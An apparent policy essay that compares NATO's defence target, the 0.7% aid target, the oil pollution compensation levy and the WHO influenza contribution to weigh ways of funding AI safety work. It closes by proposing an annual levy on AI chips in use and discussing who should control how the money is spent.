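In June 2025 NATO allies raised their spending target to 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% must go on core defence, and up to 1.5% can go on related areas such as infrastructure and protection against cyberattacks. Each ally must submit yearly plans for reaching the target. Spain said it could meet its military commitments with about 2.1%. The 1.5% category is more loosely defined, which soon led to relabelling. Italian ministers suggested that a long-planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count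 because tanks could use it.

A target based on GDP has another weakness. If a country spends 1.9% of GDP on defence and its economy shrinks by 5%, it reaches 2% without spending any more. An AI company's safety percentage could similarly rise because it spent less on capability research, even if it spent no more on safety.

### The 0.7% aid target

The UN General Assembly adopted the aid target in October 1970. Under it, each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its national product in aid by the middle of the decade. The United States never accepted the target. Sweden was the first to meet it, in 1974.

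Only four countries met the 0.7% aid target in 2024: Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. Donors as a group gave about 0.33% of their national income, roughly the same share as in 1970. Germany was above 0.7% in 2023 but fell below it the next year. Total aid fell by about 7% in 2024 and much more steeply in 2025, when the United States closed its aid agency, USAID. Germany and France have also made large cuts.

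The OECD's donor committee has had rules on what counts as aid since before 1970, and it publishes every donor's figures each year. Donors have still interpreted the rules generously. They are allowed to count the first year's cost of housing refugees in their own country, which helped Germany reach the 0.7% target in 2016. In 2022 the United Kingdom spent 29% of its aid budget on refugees at home.

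Britain's record is the best case for the aid target. Campaigners and all the main parties supported it, the country spent 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, and in 2015 Parliament made the target a legal duty. But under that law, a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and no court can order the government to pay. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 during the pandemic. In February 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for more defence, which had a spending target backed by a threat.

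### Making an AI target bite

Aid donors have had a common definition and yearly figures for half a century. These haven't been enough to make every donor meet the target, but the figures do let outsiders see who is falling short. AI companies don't yet provide such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how they divide their computing power. Computing power is a good place to start because, according to Anthropic, it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

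Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish these figures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research. An outside auditor would check the accounts. Companies would also include the report in a legal filing, so that executives could be liable if it were false. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of research computing, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire reported safety share. Such an audit could confirm that a company was near a third, but could not distinguish a company at 4% from one at 8%.

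The hardest part of NATO's target to copy for AI safety is the threat that motivates the spending. A country that spends more on defence mainly protects itself, whereas much of the benefit of safety research goes to others, which makes it more like aid. Competition could even draw money away from safety, because a company or government that fears a rival's AI is likely to spend any extra money on its own capabilities.

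A treaty would therefore have to create the threat itself. It could forbid a company to spend more than twice as much on capability research as on safety research, which is equivalent to a one-third target if the company does no other research. The company in the example, with $600 million of safety work under the strict definition, could spend only $1.2 billion on capabilities until it raised its safety budget. If the auditor also counted the $2 billion of reliability work as safety, the limit would be $5.2 billion. Because the definition could change the limit by $4 billion, companies would have a strong incentive to dispute it, so the parties would need to agree on it before the rule took effect.

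A target set as a share of research spending would also reduce safety funding during a halt. If a ban on training stronger models cut a company's research budget from $10 billion to $2 billion, the one-third it owed for safety would drop from $3.3 billion to $670 million, just when governments needed alignment research to end the halt safely. The treaty could prevent this by also setting a dollar minimum equal to what the company owed in the year before the halt. But a company that had lost its main business might be unable to pay that much, and governments would then have to cover the shortfall.

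## Charging companies: the oil spill and pandemic influenza funds

Companies that pay a levy hand over money for someone else to spend, whereas a spending target lets them keep their safety budgets and decide how to use them. Two international funds already charge companies directly, one to compensate victims of oil spills and the other to prepare countries for an influenza pandemic.

### The oil levy

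When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner's insurer pays for the damage up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage above that, up to a higher limit. Governments run the Funds and oil importers finance them. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts total compensation since 1978 at £823 million, or about £17 million a year.

The 1992 Fund Convention, reprinted in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), established the main fund. Any company, including a state-owned one, must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Oil received by companies under common control is counted together, so an importer cannot avoid contributing by splitting into subsidiaries that each receive 100,000 tonnes.

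Each autumn the member governments decide how much money the fund needs, and its director divides that sum by the tonnes of oil that all contributors received. For running costs and smaller claims, the governments asked for £8 million by March 2026. Contributors had received 1.445 billion tonnes in 2024, so each owed 0.55 pence a tonne. Large spills have separate accounts, and companies pay into them based on the oil they received in the year before the spill, so an importer cannot reduce its bill for a spill by buying less oil afterwards.

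The table uses the rates that IOPC Funds (2025) published and assumes an importer that received 10 million tonnes in every relevant year.

| Account | Total levy | Pence per tonne | Importer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8 million | 0.554 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail*, Netherlands, 2018 | £6.5 million | 0.420 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress*, Philippines, 2023 | £5 million | 0.346 | £34,586 |
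| *Marine Honour*, Singapore, 2024 | £15 million | 1.041 | £104,126 |
| **Total** | **£34.5 million** | **2.361** | **£236,073** |

If oil costs £400 a tonne, the levy adds about 0.006% to the price. Bills can rise sharply after a disaster. The sinking of the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002 led to a single levy of £75 million. Contributors get back any money left unspent in an account. After the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, they paid £118 million and recovered £51 million of it.

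By November 2025 companies had paid 99.58% of all the contributions the 1992 fund had ever levied, according to IOPC Funds (2025), a far better record than the UN has with governments. The small bills must help, but so does the law. Late payments bear interest, the fund's director can pursue a debtor, and each government must make sure that companies on its territory pay, with penalties if necessary. The government doesn't owe the money itself unless it has volunteered to. Some of the remaining debt is Iranian, and Iran's delegation told the other members that sanctions had blocked its attempts to pay.

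#### When a government does not report

The 99.58% covers only what the fund has billed, and the fund cannot bill a company it does not know about. Governments must report every year which companies received oil and how much. At the end of 2025, 30 members were missing reports, and the Dominican Republic had sent none since 1999.

The convention makes a government liable for any money the fund loses because of a missing report, although the members must first decide to claim it. The members have since added more practical penalties. If a government has two or more reports outstanding, the fund assesses that government's own claims after a spill but does not pay them until the reports arrive, though fishermen and hotel owners in the country still receive compensation. A government in breach also cannot sit on the fund's executive committee. Since 2023 the director has been able to bill companies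 using estimates based on other trusted data.

Panama and Senegal completed their missing reports in 2025, and the fund then invoiced their importers. But at the end of the year, 16 members were still subject to the rule on withheld payments because of missing reports or unpaid contributions. The threat of losing compensation gives a government little reason to comply if it does not expect a spill.

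The oil fund also lacks the two countries an AI levy would most need. The United States is only an observer, China participates only for Hong Kong, and both have domestic funds. Indian companies receive the most contributing oil, 17% of the total. In 2025 India proposed a conference to revise or amend the convention, but withdrew the proposal on the first day of the meeting.

Governments have found it much harder to extend the levy to other cargoes. They adopted a similar convention for chemicals in 1996 and revised it in 2010, partly because countries had struggled to report so many different substances. The convention is still not in force, though the Funds' director expects it to be in 2027. Advanced AI chips come in far fewer varieties than chemicals and have far fewer manufacturers, so in this respect they are more like crude oil.

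### The influenza contribution

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). Foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia feared it could not afford or obtain. The WHO's members responded in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which is a resolution, not a treaty. Under it, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the WHO's virus-sharing network give something in return.

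As part of that return, makers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests together pay $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The Framework set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56 million in 2010. More than a year after the WHO adopted the Framework, its advisers were still meeting companies to work out a formula for dividing the total, as Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan for Influenza Virus Use* (2012) reported. The WHO now uses an annual questionnaire to identify who should contribute, and a manufacturer's share depends largely on its flu sales.

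By 2026 the contribution had raised $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That is roughly nine-tenths of the $392 million that companies would have paid at the full $28 million a year from 2012 to 2025. But the yearly amount has not risen with prices. US consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, so $28 million now buys what $20 million bought in 2012.

The money has supported 86 countries. It helped Egypt's drug regulator reach a higher WHO standard and Bolivia's laboratories train staff, and WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026) describes preparedness work in North Korea. Most of this work is compliance and capacity-building, the kind of help poorer parties to an AI treaty would need to set up a regulator. Little of it is research into new vaccines.

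Manufacturers also sign contracts that promise the WHO part of their output in a pandemic. The WHO has signed more than 100, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. These contracts bind companies whatever their governments do, so an American manufacturer that has signed still owes the WHO the vaccines it promised, even though the United States left the organization in January 2026.

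No pandemic has yet tested these promises. During one, a government might ban vaccine exports until its own population had been vaccinated, as several did with Covid-19 vaccines, and the WHO could not override the ban.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a broader treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. An annex on sharing pathogens would apply a similar bargain to other diseases. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators have also discussed yearly payments by companies. Developing countries have pressed for firm obligations, while several countries with large drug industries have wanted more flexibility.

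The talks were supposed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but on 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The assembly granted it, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The treaty cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. The company contributions are therefore delaying the rest of the treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this by putting a levy in a separate protocol, but the levy might then never be adopted.

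The agreement requires much less from governments' own budgets. Under Article 9, they must promote sustained investment in research, as far as their means allow. Under Article 18, they must maintain or increase domestic funding as necessary. Article 18 also creates a mechanism to identify gaps and help countries find money. Neither article sets an amount.

A more useful research clause requires governments to develop policies for attaching conditions to the research grants they give companies, so that the resulting products reach people quickly and fairly. An AI treaty could similarly require any company that takes public money for safety research to share its findings with the other parties. This would cost governments almost nothing, but it would work only if companies want the grants, and the richest AI developers may not.

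### Proposals to charge AI companies

Most published proposals for charging AI companies would pay for something other than safety research. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that the government might take 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it, because he expected AI to eliminate many jobs. A company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $1.5 billion a year, three times the inspection budget in the earlier example. Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America* (2025) proposed that leading AI companies contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, but set no rate.

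*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies commit in advance to give away part of any very large profits. In its example scale, a company pays nothing on yearly profit up to 0.1% of world output and 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output. Rates on profit above that are higher, up to 50%. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so a company with $200 billion of profit would pay $900 million. A company that spent everything it earned on chips would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were.

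A proposal from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, comes closer to paying for compliance. *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends mandatory industry fees to fund the regulators of advanced AI models. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision, but platforms that make a loss owe nothing. An AI regulator funded this way could receive nothing from companies that were losing money but building very capable systems.

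Governments can also charge for chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, though the deal was unrelated to safety. Collecting from a handful of chip designers is much simpler than auditing every AI company. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025, so a charge of less than 0.5% on those sales would have covered the $500 million inspection budget.

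### A levy on chips

A charge on new chip sales doesn't cover the chips that companies already own, and its income would fall if a treaty reduced demand for new ones. An annual charge on chips in use, calculated like the oil levy, avoids both problems.

Suppose the world has AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s. Owners with small clusters hold 1 million of these and are exempt, and another 1 million are in countries outside the treaty. The owners of the other 18 million must together pay $500 million a year. The chip numbers are invented.

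| Situation | Chips that pay | Yearly charge per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original membership | 18 million | $27.78 |
| One owner moves 500,000 chips to a non-member | 17.5 million | $28.57 |
| A country with 12 million chips stays out | 6 million | $83.33 |

In the original case, a company with 3 million chips would owe $83 million. If it moved 500,000 of them abroad, it would save about $14 million a year on hardware that cost $15.5 billion. No company would build new data centres to save so little, so relocation is a weak objection at this rate. A country that wanted to attract data centres for other reasons might still advertise its exemption.

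The objection becomes serious if governments want much more money. A levy of $50 billion a year would cost $2,778 per chip. Moving the same 500,000 chips would then save $1.4 billion a year, or 9% of their purchase price. The oil and influenza funds both charge very little, so they don't show whether companies would pay such large bills as reliably.

Customers would bear some of the cost, as motorists presumably bear some of the oil levy. A charge of $27.78 a year is about a third of a cent per hour, or 0.1% of a $3 hourly rental. That would hardly affect a university laboratory, let alone a large company.

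Owners, cloud companies and developers would still argue over who should pay. Shipowners and oil importers have had the same argument. They agreed to adjust the split if either side bore more than 60% of the cost of claims, and a 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86%. They did not adjust it because one large case was still open. For AI, the simplest rule would be to bill whoever runs the data centre and let the companies divide the cost among themselves by contract.

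A charge on training computation would fall more directly on the activity that worries governments, but it would raise little. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $208 million at $3 per chip-hour. A 1% levy would yield $2.1 million, so funding the inspectors would take 240 such runs a year. Companies could also avoid the levy by splitting a run or stopping just below the threshold. A halt would end the legal training runs and the income from them, but the inspectors' work would continue.

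Charging companies for the chips they declare gives them a reason not to declare them, and the treaty needs those declarations. The oil fund's methods would help. The treaty body could estimate undeclared chips from manufacturers' sales records, bill for them with interest, and make a government pay for losses caused by its failure to report. It could also count companies under common control as one owner. These methods would not detect a cluster built from smuggled chips, so the levy should be low enough that it gives nobody a reason to hide one.

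A levy's main advantage over national dues is that legislatures do not have to approve the money every year. The US Congress would have to pass a law to create the charge, and could repeal it, but a president who disliked the inspectors could not cut off their funding by leaving it out of a budget. Companies would owe the levy as a debt, which a domestic court could enforce.

### Who decides how to spend the money

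AI companies have contributed voluntarily to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, for example to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund that October with just over $10 million, part of it from philanthropists. The chip levy in the example would collect that much in about a week.

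Like Britain's Alignment Project, the fund depends on donors who do not have to renew their contributions. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered the grants. After it closed, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over in 2025 and now runs a fund for research that might embarrass its members. This does not prove that the Forum has rejected any proposal for that reason, but an applicant who wanted to show that a member's product was unsafe would have reason to wonder whether the Forum would judge the proposal fairly.

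A compulsory levy reduces this conflict only if companies have no control over the spending. In the oil fund, governments vote on the budget and industry groups attend as observers. Company-paid audits under the White House Accord lack that separation. American drug regulation falls in between. Fees from manufacturers pay for most of the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees. Reviews have become faster since the fees began in 1992, which patients also wanted, but critics argue that the agency now gives too much weight to the companies' deadlines.

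AI companies could still legitimately contribute to a research programme, for example by providing access to models and knowledge of which problems matter. They could advise a grant panel without voting on it. The treaty could also fix research's share of the levy, say at a fifth, so that companies could not lobby each year to move money from studies of their own models to other uses they prefer.

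The concentration of chip ownership is harder to fix. The oil levy draws on importers in 59 territories, but a few companies own most AI chips. The company with 3 million chips in the example would supply a sixth of the inspectors' income, and could use some of the leverage that large payers have at the UN. Its government might also be reluctant to sue a national champion. The oil convention lets governments choose to take over their companies' debts. An AI treaty could make this compulsory after six months, so that a government that protected a company from the levy would have to pay it instead.
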